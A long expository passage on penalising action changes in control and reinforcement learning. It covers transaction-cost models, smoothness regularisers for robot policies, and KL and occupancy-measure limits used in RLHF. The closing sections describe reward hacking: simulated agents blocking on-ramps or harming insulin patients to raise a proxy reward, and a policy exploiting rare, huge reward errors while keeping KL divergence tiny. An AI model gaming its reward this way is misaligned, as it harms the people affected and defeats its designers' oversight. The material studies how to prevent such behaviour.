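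Suppose the valve and its target are both at 50, and the target then rises by 1 point a minute. The agent treats each rise as permanent and expects no further rises. With the proportional charge of 20, the valve stays still for two minutes and then follows at 1 point a minute, always 2 points behind. With the fixed charge of 45, it waits until the gap reaches 3, jumps 3 points, and waits again. Economists call this pattern lumpy adjustment. *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (2013) describes the same difference for randomly moving targets. A proportional charge leads to endless tiny trades at the edge of the band, while a fixed charge leads to a limited number of large ones. If an investor pays both kinds of charge, the best trade ends between the edge of the band and the target.

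A fixed charge meant to restrain an agent can also push it to an extreme action. In *Goal-based portfolio selection with fixed transaction costs* (2025), the investor wants to reach particular sums of money, and the no-trade region is no longer symmetric around the target. Because the charge reduces profits, the best strategy at some levels of wealth is to put everything into the stock, a bolder choice than the investor would make if trading were free.

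The forms differ less in their average results than in the paths they produce. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues note that proportional, fixed and quadratic costs have very similar effects on investors' welfare and average trading volume. A designer who cares only about total reward and total movement can therefore choose whichever form is easiest to use. The choice matters much more if the designer wants to avoid large single steps.

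### When the permitted range moves

So far the agent could choose any setting, but in practice outside conditions may rule some out. For example, the safe range for the valve may shift every minute with the pressure in the mains. Jantschgi, Nax and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Volatility*, study an agent that must choose from a randomly moving range and is penalised only for changing its action. They assume that the penalty is strictly convex, so each extra unit of change adds more to the penalty than the last. The quadratic penalty meets this condition, but the proportional and fixed penalties do not.

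An agent that moves only when the allowed range forces it to can incur a larger total penalty than one that moves earlier. In one of their examples, the agent stands at 0 and expects the range to move up. It may choose anything from 0 to 1 in the next period, and anything from 0.5 to 1 in the period after that. If it stays at 0 and then jumps to 0.5, the squared changes add up to 0.25. If it moves to 0.25 first and then to 0.5, they add up to 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

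Jantschgi and colleagues prove that, under the best policy, the agent always works out a preferred action from its previous one, without using the new range of permitted actions. Once the range is known, it picks the permitted action closest to that preference. If the penalty depends only on the size of the change and the range tends to return to the same region, the preferred action lies between the previous action and a fixed central point.

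They computed this rule for a range whose ends are two random numbers, drawn afresh each period. On the valve's scale of 0 to 100, the agent should drift about 12% of the way from its last setting towards 50, so after a setting of 20 it would prefer about 24. The drift hardly matters here, because repeating the last setting, or choosing the nearest permitted one when that is impossible, achieves over 99% of what the best rule achieves. Always choosing the middle of the range doubles the total of squared changes.

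Repeating the last action is exactly optimal if the penalty depends only on the size of the change and the range follows the agent, so that moving the valve up by 5 also moves the next range up by 5 on average. No setting is then safer than another, and moving early gains nothing. Jantschgi and colleagues argue that this helps explain a common rule on stock exchanges. When several prices would clear an auction, the New York Stock Exchange, for example, picks the one closest to a reference price.

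If the designer instead penalises variance, the average squared distance of the actions from their mean, the best policy is to always aim for one constant setting, however far away it is. Suppose the range has forced the valve down to 10 and then opens up completely. An agent penalised for squared changes moves to about 15, while an agent penalised for variance jumps straight back to 50. The variance penalty does not count the jump itself, but every minute spent away from the centre adds to the variance. In the same example, this policy has 41% less variance than repeating the last setting. But a designer who wants a stable valve and measures stability by variance will get the large jumps that an action-change penalty is meant to prevent.

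### When the effects of a change linger

The quadratic rule assumes that a move incurs its whole cost immediately. But a large share purchase pushes the price up for some time, so the next purchase also costs more. The valve has the same problem if the pressure takes several minutes to settle after each move.

Obizhaeva and Wang (2013), in *Optimal trading strategy and supply/demand dynamics*, study a trader who must buy a given number of shares by a deadline. The best plan is to start with a large purchase, continue with a steady flow of small ones and finish with another large purchase. Alfonsi, Fruth and Schied (2007), in *Optimal execution strategies in limit order books with general shape functions*, give a closed formula for equally spaced trades. If the trader must cover a total X in n trades, and a share s of each disturbance is left when the next trade comes, the first and last trades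 are each

X / [(n − 2)(1 − s) + 2]

and the trades in between divide the rest equally. For a valve that must travel 10 points in five moves, the formula gives:

| Share of the disturbance left after a minute | Move 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.35 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 4.35 |

The first move is large because no disturbance remains from earlier moves. Each middle move only replaces the disturbance that has faded since the previous move. At s = 0.5, for instance, half of the first 2.86 fades in a minute, so the next move is 1.43. The last move is large because no later move is affected by the disturbance it causes. If the disturbance never faded, every schedule would have the same cost.

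This schedule depends only on the speed of recovery and the time available, not on the size of the disturbance per point. The savings over equal steps are often modest. In the valve example with s = 0.5, they are about 4%. In Obizhaeva and Wang's example of a large order spread over a day, the saving is 1.9% if the price recovers halfway in 5.4 minutes and 7.4% if that takes 27 minutes.

The large final move comes from the deadline, but the large first move can occur without one. Gârleanu and Pedersen extended their model, which has no deadline, to include trades with lasting effects on prices. When all the price effects are lasting, the investor's first trade is larger than in the original model, and the position can jump even in continuous time. The investor pays for the accumulated effect of all the trades, so they gain less by spreading them out and have more reason to reach the better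 position early.

A designer who wants to account for lingering effects and still avoid jumps can add a quadratic penalty on speed. *Optimal Execution among N Traders with Transient Price Impact* (2025) notes that this penalty replaces the large trades at the start and end with fast but continuous trading. A small penalty leaves the trading nearly as abrupt as before.

### Matching the form to the purpose

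A penalty that represents a real expense should have the same shape as that expense. If the aim is only gradual movement, the designer can choose the shape freely.

| Purpose | Suitable form | What the agent does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach a target smoothly, and faster when far away | Quadratic penalty on each change | Closes a constant fraction of the gap | Large first steps when the gap is large |
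| Avoid small corrections when wear depends on total distance travelled | Proportional charge | Ignores small gaps, otherwise moves to the edge of a band | No limit on the size of a jump |
| Avoid frequent changes when each one has a set-up cost, such as a technician's visit | Fixed charge per change | Waits, then moves all the way | Rare but large jumps |
| Guarantee a maximum speed | Hard cap per step | Moves at the cap until it arrives | No restraint on small, frequent moves |
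| Limit speed and also damp small movements | Hard cap with a quadratic penalty | Moves at the cap, then slows near the target | Two numbers to set |
| Stay close to one level over the long run | Penalty on variance | Returns to that level as soon as it can | Large jumps after a forced departure |
| Account for disturbances that take time to fade | Charge on the accumulated disturbance, with a quadratic charge on speed | Moves quickly at first, then more slowly | Needs an estimate of the recovery speed |

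## Training an agent with a penalty on action changes

An investor who knows the cost of every trade can solve for the best policy, but a robot or heating controller usually has to learn its policy by trial and error. Its designer must therefore also decide where in training to apply the penalty. The designer can add it to the reward, to the loss that trains the policy, or to the training of the critic, the part of the agent that estimates Q-values. Another option is to leave training unchanged and filter the policy's output.

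Most work on this question uses actor-critic algorithms such as PPO, SAC and TD3. The actor is a neural network that picks actions, and training moves it towards actions that a second network, the critic, rates highly.

### Where the penalty can go

If the penalty is part of the reward, it is also part of the Q-values, so the agent accounts for changes it will have to make later, as the many-period rule requires. The agent must be able to observe its previous action. Ahmed and colleagues add the last three actions to the state because their most elaborate penalty compares four consecutive actions.

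This approach is weak because the agent has to discover smooth behaviour by chance. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* explains that training adds random noise to the actions, and the network learns to reproduce some of the resulting jitter because it happens to earn a high reward. The penalty can only counter this through the same noisy trial and error. Designers also tend to keep the penalty small so that it doesn't interfere with the task, and on hard tasks it may then have no effect.

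A penalty in the policy loss acts more directly, because the training program can calculate how each of the actor's parameters affects the penalty instead of finding out by experiment. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) reports that such penalties add computation only during training. But the Q-values no longer include the penalty, so training pulls the agent's actions in successive states closer together without teaching it to plan ahead to avoid changes.

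The program can calculate this loss even if the agent cannot observe its last action, but an agent without that information cannot approach a target in steps. Suppose the valve's policy depends only on the target, which stays at 40 for an hour and then at 50 for an hour. The same target always produces the same setting, so the policy can reduce the jump only by changing the setting less than the target changes, for example from 42 to 48. The valve then jumps by 6 instead of 10 but stays 2 points off target for both hours. If the state includes the last setting, the policy can move the valve gradually from 40 to 50.

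A filter changes the policy's output before it reaches the equipment. An exponential moving average, for example, applies the partial-adjustment rule to the network's output, with k set by the designer. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a network that had been trained without one. The network overshot slightly and oscillated with a median filter or a moving average, and it lost control completely with a finite impulse response filter, which takes a weighted sum of recent outputs. The network had learned how the system responds to its outputs, and the filter altered that response. Adding a filter during training could make learning fail unless the state included recent history, and even then the method worked only on simple tasks, not on their drone.

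A filter also doesn't remove the incentive to jump. Suppose the valve is at 40, k is 0.371, and the reward favours reaching 50 at once. An agent that trains with the filter can learn to output 67, which makes the filter move the valve straight to 50.

For agents that choose from a list of actions, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, trained a second controller to set the probability μ of repeating the last action, based on the state and that action. Otherwise, the ordinary policy chooses. They prove that some μ gives no more switching and no less return than the ordinary policy, but μ = 0 satisfies that trivially, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments. In four driving tasks and four Atari games, it switched actions much less than the standard algorithms did, with about the same return. In one driving run,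 the controller suppressed a pointless lane change and later allowed a necessary one.

| Where the designer intervenes | What the agent must observe | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Its previous action, or several | Needs tuning, and the agent learns it by trial and error |
| Policy loss | Nothing extra, but its previous action if it is to move in steps | Q-values ignore the penalty |
| Critic | The same | Alters the Q-values themselves |
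| Output filter | Recent actions, if it trains with the filter | Slower response to disturbances |

### Which motions each term allows

Mysore and colleagues introduced the best-known loss penalty, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS). Training maximises

J − λ_T‖π(s_t) − π(s_(t+1))‖ − λ_S‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖

where J is the algorithm's usual objective and π(s) is the action that the policy picks in state s. The temporal term compares the actions in two successive states. The spatial term compares the action in the present state with the action in s̄, a copy of that state with random noise added. It teaches the valve agent not to react differently to 19.9 and 20.1 degrees, a difference that may come from the thermometer.

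A roughness score measures the jitter in the trained agent's actions, with higher values meaning more jitter. It is calculated by splitting the sequence of actions into waves of different frequencies and averaging their amplitudes, giving more weight to faster waves. The score suits a designer who worries about wear, but a slow drift of the valve from 40 to 100 barely raises it.

On a real drone, the two terms had different effects. The earlier controller in this table had learned from a reward carefully designed for smoothness.

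| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Roughness score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier neural controller | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Spatial term only | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| Both terms | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |

The drone trained with both terms followed the pilot's commands less accurately, but Mysore and colleagues considered its accuracy acceptable for flight. All ten controllers they trained this way were fit to fly, compared with only a handful from the earlier method.

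The temporal term in CAPS penalises the distance between consecutive actions rather than its square, so the penalty is proportional to the size of the change. This discourages the agent from moving the valve back and forth, but a designer who wants small steps would do better to square the difference.

Even a squared difference treats a steady change much like a zigzag. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to penalise the change in the change instead. The loss in their method, Grad-CAPS, is

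‖(a_t − a_(t−1)) − (a_(t+1) − a_t)‖

A valve incurs no loss while it opens by a steady 2 points a minute, but one that alternates between 40 and 42 incurs a loss of 4 each minute. Lee and colleagues also scale the loss down when the action has moved a lot over the two steps. Otherwise the agent could reduce the loss by making all its movements smaller.

Ahmed and colleagues put the corresponding squared penalties in the reward and added one of third order, on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes:

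λ‖a_t − 3a_(t−1) + 3a_(t−2) − a_(t−3)‖²

The table gives the sums of the squared differences for several movements of the valve, which is at rest before and after each one.

| Moves, in points per minute | First-order | Second-order | Third-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 10 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| Five steps of 2 | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Steps of 1, 2.5, 3, 2.5 and 1 | 23.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Up 2, down 2, up 2, down 2 | 16 | 56 | 208 |
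| Sixty steps of 1, from 40 to 100 | 60 | 2 | 4 |

The first-order penalty favours equal steps and is slightly lower for the zigzag than for the useful journey to 50. The second-order penalty is high for the zigzag but zero at constant speed. The third-order penalty is zero at constant acceleration as well, so it favours movements that build up and die away gently. Both higher-order penalties are very small for the hour-long drift that overheats the building, because its speed is nearly constant.

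Grad-CAPS preserves more of the agent's ability to move quickly than CAPS does. In a test where the agent had to follow a cosine wave, the agent scored −14.2 with Grad-CAPS, −16.6 without any penalty and −20.7 with the temporal term of CAPS, which flattened the wave. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, CAPS lowered the return from 13,060 to 10,126, while Grad-CAPS achieved 13,092. But Grad-CAPS reduced the average change in action by only 10%, compared with 39% for CAPS.

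Ahmed and colleagues found that the third-order penalty produced the smoothest behaviour on all four of their simulated tasks. It cut the variation in jerk by 79% on Half-Cheetah and by 77% on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The return fell by about 30% on both, a larger loss than the "modest performance cost" they describe. On a lunar landing task, the return rose from 204 to 230.

Their comparison favours the third-order penalty in two ways. They measured smoothness by jerk, which is the quantity this penalty targets. They also gave all three penalties the same weight, 0.1, although when actions zigzag steadily, the squared third differences are 16 times the squared first differences. The third-order penalty was therefore much heavier in practice, and a first-order penalty with a larger weight might have done as well.

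Ahmed and colleagues also tested the penalties on a simulated heating and ventilation system for two zones, with dynamics fitted to data from a real building. The agent controlled temperature settings and dampers, and smooth control reduced equipment switching by 60%. They rely on earlier research for the claim that this should save energy on start-ups.

### CATS: smoothing over time alone

The spatial term of CAPS protects against noisy sensors, but it also discourages the policy from distinguishing between states that call for different actions. Ahn, Lee and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) that the temporal term can also protect against noise, and their method, CATS, drops the spatial term.

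Their argument begins with two states, u and v, from which the agent can reach the same next state s′. The temporal penalty pulls the action in u towards the action in s′, and does the same for v. The actions in u and v should therefore also move closer together. Let μ(s) be the policy's action in state s, without exploration noise, and define

L_T = average of ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖² over the transitions from s to s′

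L_S = average of ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² over pairs of states that lead to the same s′

Ahn and colleagues prove that L_S ≤ 2L_T. For a given s′, let m be the average action in the states that lead to it. The average squared distance of those actions from μ(s′) is their variance around m plus the squared distance from m to μ(s′). The variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. Averaging over all next states gives

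L_T = ½L_S + average of ‖m − μ(s′)‖²

and the last term cannot be negative.

Suppose two equally common states lead to the same s′, and the valve agent picks 46 in one, 54 in the other and 50 in s′. Both actions are 4 points from 50, so L_T is 4² = 16. Two independent draws from the two earlier states give the same state half the time and actions 8 points apart the other half, so L_S is 8²/2 = 32, twice L_T. If the action in s′ were 52, L_T would rise to 20 and L_S would still be 32.

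The proof does not cover states that are close together but lead to different places. Ahn and colleagues assume that nearby states often share possible next states, which is plausible for a room at 19.9 or 20.1 degrees but less so for a ball at the edge of a table. They tested the effect on two simulated walking robots by comparing the actions chosen in states whose next states were nearly the same. On Hopper, with PPO, the average squared difference between the actions fell from 0.384 to 0.006. When they added noise directly to the policies' inputs, CATS was about as insensitive to it as several methods with an explicit spatial penalty, except with SAC on the lunar landing task.

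CATS increases the penalty gradually during training. After n of the N planned interactions with the environment, the penalty weight is

λ × n/N

The agent can first learn what earns reward and then learn to do it smoothly. The penalty weight is λ at the end of training, so the designer still controls the penalty's final strength directly.

Ahn and colleagues tested CATS with PPO and SAC on five simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. It reduced the roughness score by 63% on average. The largest improvement came with PPO on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the score fell from 1.464 to 0.127 and the return rose from 1,411 to 2,973. On the lunar landing task with PPO, roughness fell only from 0.209 to 0.194.

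The ramp-up does not explain the result on Ant, because a constant weight of λ/2 gave a return of 3,024 and a roughness of 0.163. It mattered more elsewhere:

| Penalty weight during training | Ant with SAC: return | Ant with SAC: roughness | Walker with PPO: return | Walker with PPO: roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.286 | 3,510 | 1.682 |
| Constant, λ/2 | 3,129 | 0.532 | 3,777 | 0.459 |
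| Constant, λ | 2,572 | 0.290 | 3,188 | 0.342 |
| Rising from 0 to λ | 4,251 | 0.557 | 4,071 | 0.407 |

On Ant with SAC, a constant penalty made the agent's actions smoother but made it worse at its task, while the rising penalty achieved most of the smoothness without any loss of return. The differences on Walker, a two-legged robot, are less certain because its returns varied so much between runs.

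The comparison gives CATS some advantage over rival methods. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS for their own set-up and chose the smoothest version whose return was close to or above the unpenalised agent's, while most rivals ran with settings from an earlier paper. CATS took less computing time to train than any rival, about 20% more than training without a penalty.

When Ahn and colleagues added noise to the sensor readings of Hopper and Walker, agents trained with CATS acted more smoothly and earned higher returns than unpenalised agents at every noise level. Under the strongest noise, the PPO agent on Hopper had a return of 1,743 and a roughness of 0.627 with CATS, compared with 1,343 and 1.936 without the penalty. CAPS agents were slightly smoother than CATS agents in some of the noisiest Walker tests, so an explicit spatial term may still help.

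Policies trained in simulation then ran on a real robot arm, the Franka Research 3. In one task, the arm had to bring its end to within 10 centimetres of a target and keep it there for a second. All the methods succeeded every time in simulation. On the real arm, plain PPO oscillated so much that it reached only 3 of 36 targets, while CAPS reached 18 and CATS 26. When the arm had to stay within 5 centimetres, CATS succeeded only 6 times. In a second task, placing a cube on a table, CATS succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, CAPS in 6 and PPO in 4, but there were too few attempts to tell the methods apart. Smoothness clearly helped the real arm hold its position, but didn't make it perform as well as in simulation.

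### Penalising the critic

CAPS, Grad-CAPS and CATS do not change the critic, although jitter can begin there. If the critic gives two very different actions almost equal values, a tiny change in the state can reverse their ranking and make the actor switch from one to the other. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) measured how often the direction in which the critic pushes the action reverses from one step to the next. With TD3, this happened on 25.4% of steps in a pendulum task and 9.0% on Walker. The paper's method, PAVE, penalises the critic and reduced these figures to 2.3% and 1.4%.

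*POISE* (November 2026) proposes a single penalty based on the critic's estimate of the value the agent would lose by keeping its last action for one more step. Suppose the Q-value of a valve setting a falls by (b/2)(a − 50)² on either side of 50, and the best setting then moves to 54. If the agent keeps the valve at 50, it loses (b/2) × 4², or 8b. When b is small, the critic's estimates for 50 and 54 are almost equal, so the loss is small.

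The method estimates this loss from the shape of the critic, without finding the new best action. Let u be the change in the Q-value's slope at the old action, and let B be the Q-value's curvature there. The best action then moves by about u/B, and the loss is about ½u²/B. For the valve, u is 4b and B is b, which again gives a move of 4 and a loss of 8b. With several actions at once, B is a matrix and the loss becomes ½uᵀB⁻¹u. This approximation requires the old action to be at a peak of the Q-value. Where the critic has no such peak, the method uses the absolute value of the curvature, with a lower limit to keep the penalty finite.

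On six simulated tasks with TD3, POISE cut the roughness score by a factor of 5.9 on average, compared with 2.2 for PAVE, the best earlier method. The return rose by 14% on Ant, fell by 11% on Hopper, and did not clearly change on the other four tasks. With SAC, whose agents are smoother to begin with, POISE cut roughness by a factor of 2.3, but the return was 15% lower on Hopper and about 6% lower on Walker and Ant.

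The POISE policies also lost less of their return under slow control. When each action had to last for four steps, they lost 42% on Hopper and 34% on Walker, while the other agents lost between 81% and 100% on these tasks. One would expect this result from a penalty on the value lost by holding an action.

These results come from simulations with at most eight action dimensions, and each task used the weight that did best in the test runs. A single weight chosen on separate runs gave even smoother control with TD3 but a lower return on four of the six tasks. *POISE* doesn't compare its method with CATS in experiments. On Ant with SAC, which both papers used, CATS divided roughness by 4.1 and POISE by 3.1. But the unpenalised agents had returns of 3,656 in one paper and 5,380 in the other, so these figures don't show which method is better.

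### When the penalty backfires

Penalising action changes in the reward can make an agent's behaviour less smooth. Chen and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the reward whenever a simulated car switched actions, for example from accelerating to changing lanes. On a two-way road, this reduced switching with all three algorithms they tried. At an intersection, where rewards were sparse (most steps earned nothing), the penalty was counterproductive. Ahn and colleagues cite this paper and two others for the finding that reward penalties can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse.

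Chen and colleagues suspect that the penalty changed the reward so much that training got stuck on a poor policy. In the valve example, this could happen if the agent earns a point only when the setting is exactly 50, because the penalty is then its only learning signal until it finds 50 by chance. This would more easily explain an agent that stops moving than one that switches more often. A penalty that starts at zero and gradually increases, as in CATS, would let the agent find the reward first, but Ahn and colleagues tested this only with the penalty in the policy loss.

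Too much smoothing can also remove changes that the task requires. Cao, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car*, adapted CAPS to a 1/18-scale car that steers by camera. In simulation, the smoothed agent completed 87 of 100 runs, against 59 without the penalty. But the smoothed agent did not brake and steer sharply enough in tight bends, and lost control there.

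Their remedy was to multiply both penalties by a weight that depends on the situation:

√(speed × reward)

Speed and reward are both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. When both are 1, the penalty has a weight of 1 and the car learns to keep its action steady. If either drops to 0.1, the weight falls to 0.32. If both do, it falls to 0.1, and training hardly discourages a sudden change. With this adaptive weight, the car completed 95 of 100 runs, and its average lap time fell slightly, from 13.34 to 13.10 seconds. On a real track, the agent without a penalty finished 7 of 15 attempts, the smoothed agent finished 9, and the agent with the adaptive weight finished 11.

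These figures come from one trained model per method, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The remedy also depends on a suitable reward. If a car approaches a bend at full speed and its reward is still high, the penalty on action changes has its maximum weight just when the car should start to brake.

The racing car results also complicate the case for temporal smoothing alone, since the car completed 65 runs with only the temporal term and 84 with only the spatial term. Cao and colleagues suggest that camera images vary so much that an agent has to train on altered versions, such as rotated or shifted ones. CATS worked on a robot arm that used images, but that agent also received the target's coordinates and readings from its joints.

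For some tasks, the best policy involves abrupt changes in action. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) gives the example of swinging a hanging pendulum upright, where the ideal push reverses suddenly at certain positions. The paper's networks have a built-in limit on how much the action can change per unit change in the state. With a limit of 4, the agent scored −157, close to the −153 it scored without one, and it kept the pendulum upright under deliberate disturbances that made the unlimited agent fail. With a limit of 3, training no longer produced scores that high, probably because no network that smooth can do the task well.

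## Limiting how far the whole policy moves

Designers limit how far an agent's policy can move from another policy. During training, the limit keeps each updated policy close to the one that produced the training data. It can also keep the finished policy close to a trusted reference policy, in case the reward is faulty.

In a given state, the KL divergence of a policy π from a reference policy π₀ is

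KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. The unit is the nat. Suppose the reference policy sets the valve to 40 with probability 0.9 and to 50 with probability 0.1. A policy that picks each setting half the time is 0.51 nats away, and one that always picks 50 is 2.3 nats away. The measure compares probabilities, not settings, so a policy that always picks 41 is as far away as one that always picks 100. Both are infinitely far, because the reference policy never picks either.

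### Keeping each update small

Many algorithms train in rounds, in which they run the current policy, estimate how much better or worse than average each action was (its advantage), and adjust the policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain that KL limits keep the policy close to the one that collected the data, where these estimates are reliable. The trust region is the set of policies close enough for the estimates to be trusted. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) keeps each update within this region by limiting the KL divergence between the old and new policies.

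PPO works with the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one. It maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Take an action with a probability of 10%, and let ε be 0.2. If the action is good, the objective stops rewarding an increase at 12%. If it is bad, the objective stops rewarding a decrease at 8%. The policy can still overshoot, because clipping removes the incentive to go further but does not forbid it. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) describes a variant that clips when the KL divergence passes a threshold, whatever the ratio.

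All these limits apply to one update at a time, so a trust region limits how fast the policy learns but not how far it moves in total. For example, an action whose probability grows by a fifth in each of 13 updates goes from 0.1% to more than 1%.

Small updates matter most when rewards are rare. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested GRPO, a version of PPO for language models that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. The experiments added a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that had generated the latest data. Without the penalty, the error grew during training when the only reward was sparse and came at the end of a task.

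### Staying near a reference policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train a language model to maximise

E[R(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where R(y) is the predicted reward for answer y, π₀ is the model before this training, and β is the penalty weight. Kwa and colleagues describe the main purpose of the penalty as limiting the damage from errors in the reward model, which is most accurate on answers like those it learned from.

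This problem has an exact solution. If the model becomes slightly more likely to give answer y, the objective changes at the rate R(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1). At the optimum, this rate is the same for every answer, since otherwise the model could gain by moving probability from one answer to another. The logarithm must therefore equal R(y)/β plus a constant. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the result:

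π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that setting the valve to 50 earns 1 more than setting it to 40, and that the reference policy picks 50 10% of the time. The best policy picks 50 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1. It never picks a setting that the reference policy never picks, however large the reward.

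When a task has many steps, Q-values replace R(y). *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves that the gap between the best possible penalised score and any policy's penalised score is then exactly β times that policy's expected total KL divergence from the best policy.

In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), GRPO's usual objective includes both kinds of limit. The objective clips changes relative to the policy that generated the latest answers and penalises KL divergence from a fixed reference policy.

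### Small changes in probability, large changes in outcome

Suppose the reference policy has a 0.1% chance per minute of slamming the valve shut and cracking a pipe, and training raises this chance to 1%. The KL divergence per minute is

0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.023 − 0.009 = 0.014 nats

which is about a thirty-sixth of the divergence of the policy that picks 40 and 50 equally often. Yet over 100 minutes the chance of a cracked pipe rises from 10% to 63%. By the formula for the best policy, slamming the valve only has to look better than the alternative by 2.3β for this to happen.

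The total over the run is a better warning than the figure per minute. If the run ends when the pipe cracks, the total is about 0.9 nats. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole runs is at least as large as the divergence between their probabilities for any single event. A budget of 0.1 nats for the entire 100 minutes would therefore keep the chance of a cracked pipe below 25%. A budget of 0.1 nats per minute would allow far more divergence than the policy in the example has.

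### Comparing visited states instead of actions

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes comparing the states that the two policies reach. The agent maximises a proxy for the true reward, which is the one the designer cares about. The two rewards have a correlation r on the states and actions of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy earns.

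Laidlaw and colleagues use an example much like the cracked pipe to argue against comparing actions. Suppose the base policy has a 1% chance per minute of jamming the valve for good, and the new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence is only 0.004 nats per minute, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of discounted time before the jam falls from a half to a third. If the proxy favours the jammed state, the agent gains from this change. They prove that for almost any penalty on the average distance between actions, however heavy, there is a task where a policy improves the penalised score and lowers the true reward. Averaging is part of the problem, since a sum over the whole run would grow with the run's length.

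Their alternative uses the occupancy measure, which is the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. They compare occupancy measures by the χ² divergence, the new policy's average value of

(new share / base share) − 1

The χ² divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when the agent visits states that the base policy rarely visits. If the agent spends 1% of its time in a state where the base policy spends 0.001%, that state adds 0.07 to the KL divergence and 10 to the χ² divergence.

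For a policy that visits only what the base policy sometimes visits, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r)[gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. For example, suppose r is 0.6 and the proxy reward rises by 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.33. If χ² is 4, it may have fallen by as much as 1. The guarantee can also be useless, because in some tasks a better policy exists but the right-hand side is never positive.

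Their experiments compared the penalties in several simulations. In one, self-driving cars among human drivers earned a proxy reward for average speed, and without a penalty they learned to block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic flowing. Another agent set pandemic restrictions but ignored the political damage they caused, and a third gave insulin to diabetes patients in a way that saved money but harmed their health. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

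| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 |
| KL between occupancy measures | −1.25 | −11.7 | −48.9 |
| χ² between occupancy measures | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 |
| Base policy, without further training | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 |

The action penalty prevented the worst results in every environment, but it clearly improved on the base policy only in traffic. The occupancy penalty made the largest difference for insulin, where small changes in dose add up to very different blood sugar levels.

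These figures use the best penalty weight for each method. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the weight using the true reward, which a designer would not know. They also found that the occupancy-penalised agent still visited states that the base policy never visited. The method estimates occupancy ratios with a second network that learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and this network had been trained too little. Training it more greatly reduced the visits.

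Liu and colleagues instead train the agent against the worst true reward compatible with the correlation r. Their agents did better in the worst case, which is unsurprising because the method optimises for it, and did about as well as the others on the actual true reward.

For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of words leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two measures to differ once language models held long conversations or used tools, as agents now do.

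### Rewards with rare, enormous errors

KL divergence still has weaknesses when it is measured over visited states. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The agent can then occasionally collect an enormous mistaken reward and behave like the base model the rest of the time.

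Suppose the base policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy that raises this probability to 10/t adds at least about 10 to the average reward.

| Rewards made more common | How often they now occur | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats |

The agent can keep the same average gain while making the KL divergence arbitrarily small by pursuing ever rarer and larger rewards. If those rewards are errors, the designer does not benefit from them. If the reward were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL limit of 0.0024 nats would allow an average gain of only 0.07.

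This strategy works less well against the χ² divergence, which in the example rises from about 100,000 to 10 million as the KL divergence shrinks. An inequality in the proofs of Laidlaw and colleagues limits the gain in proxy reward to √χ² standard deviations, so a small χ² rules out a huge gain whenever the reward has a finite variance.

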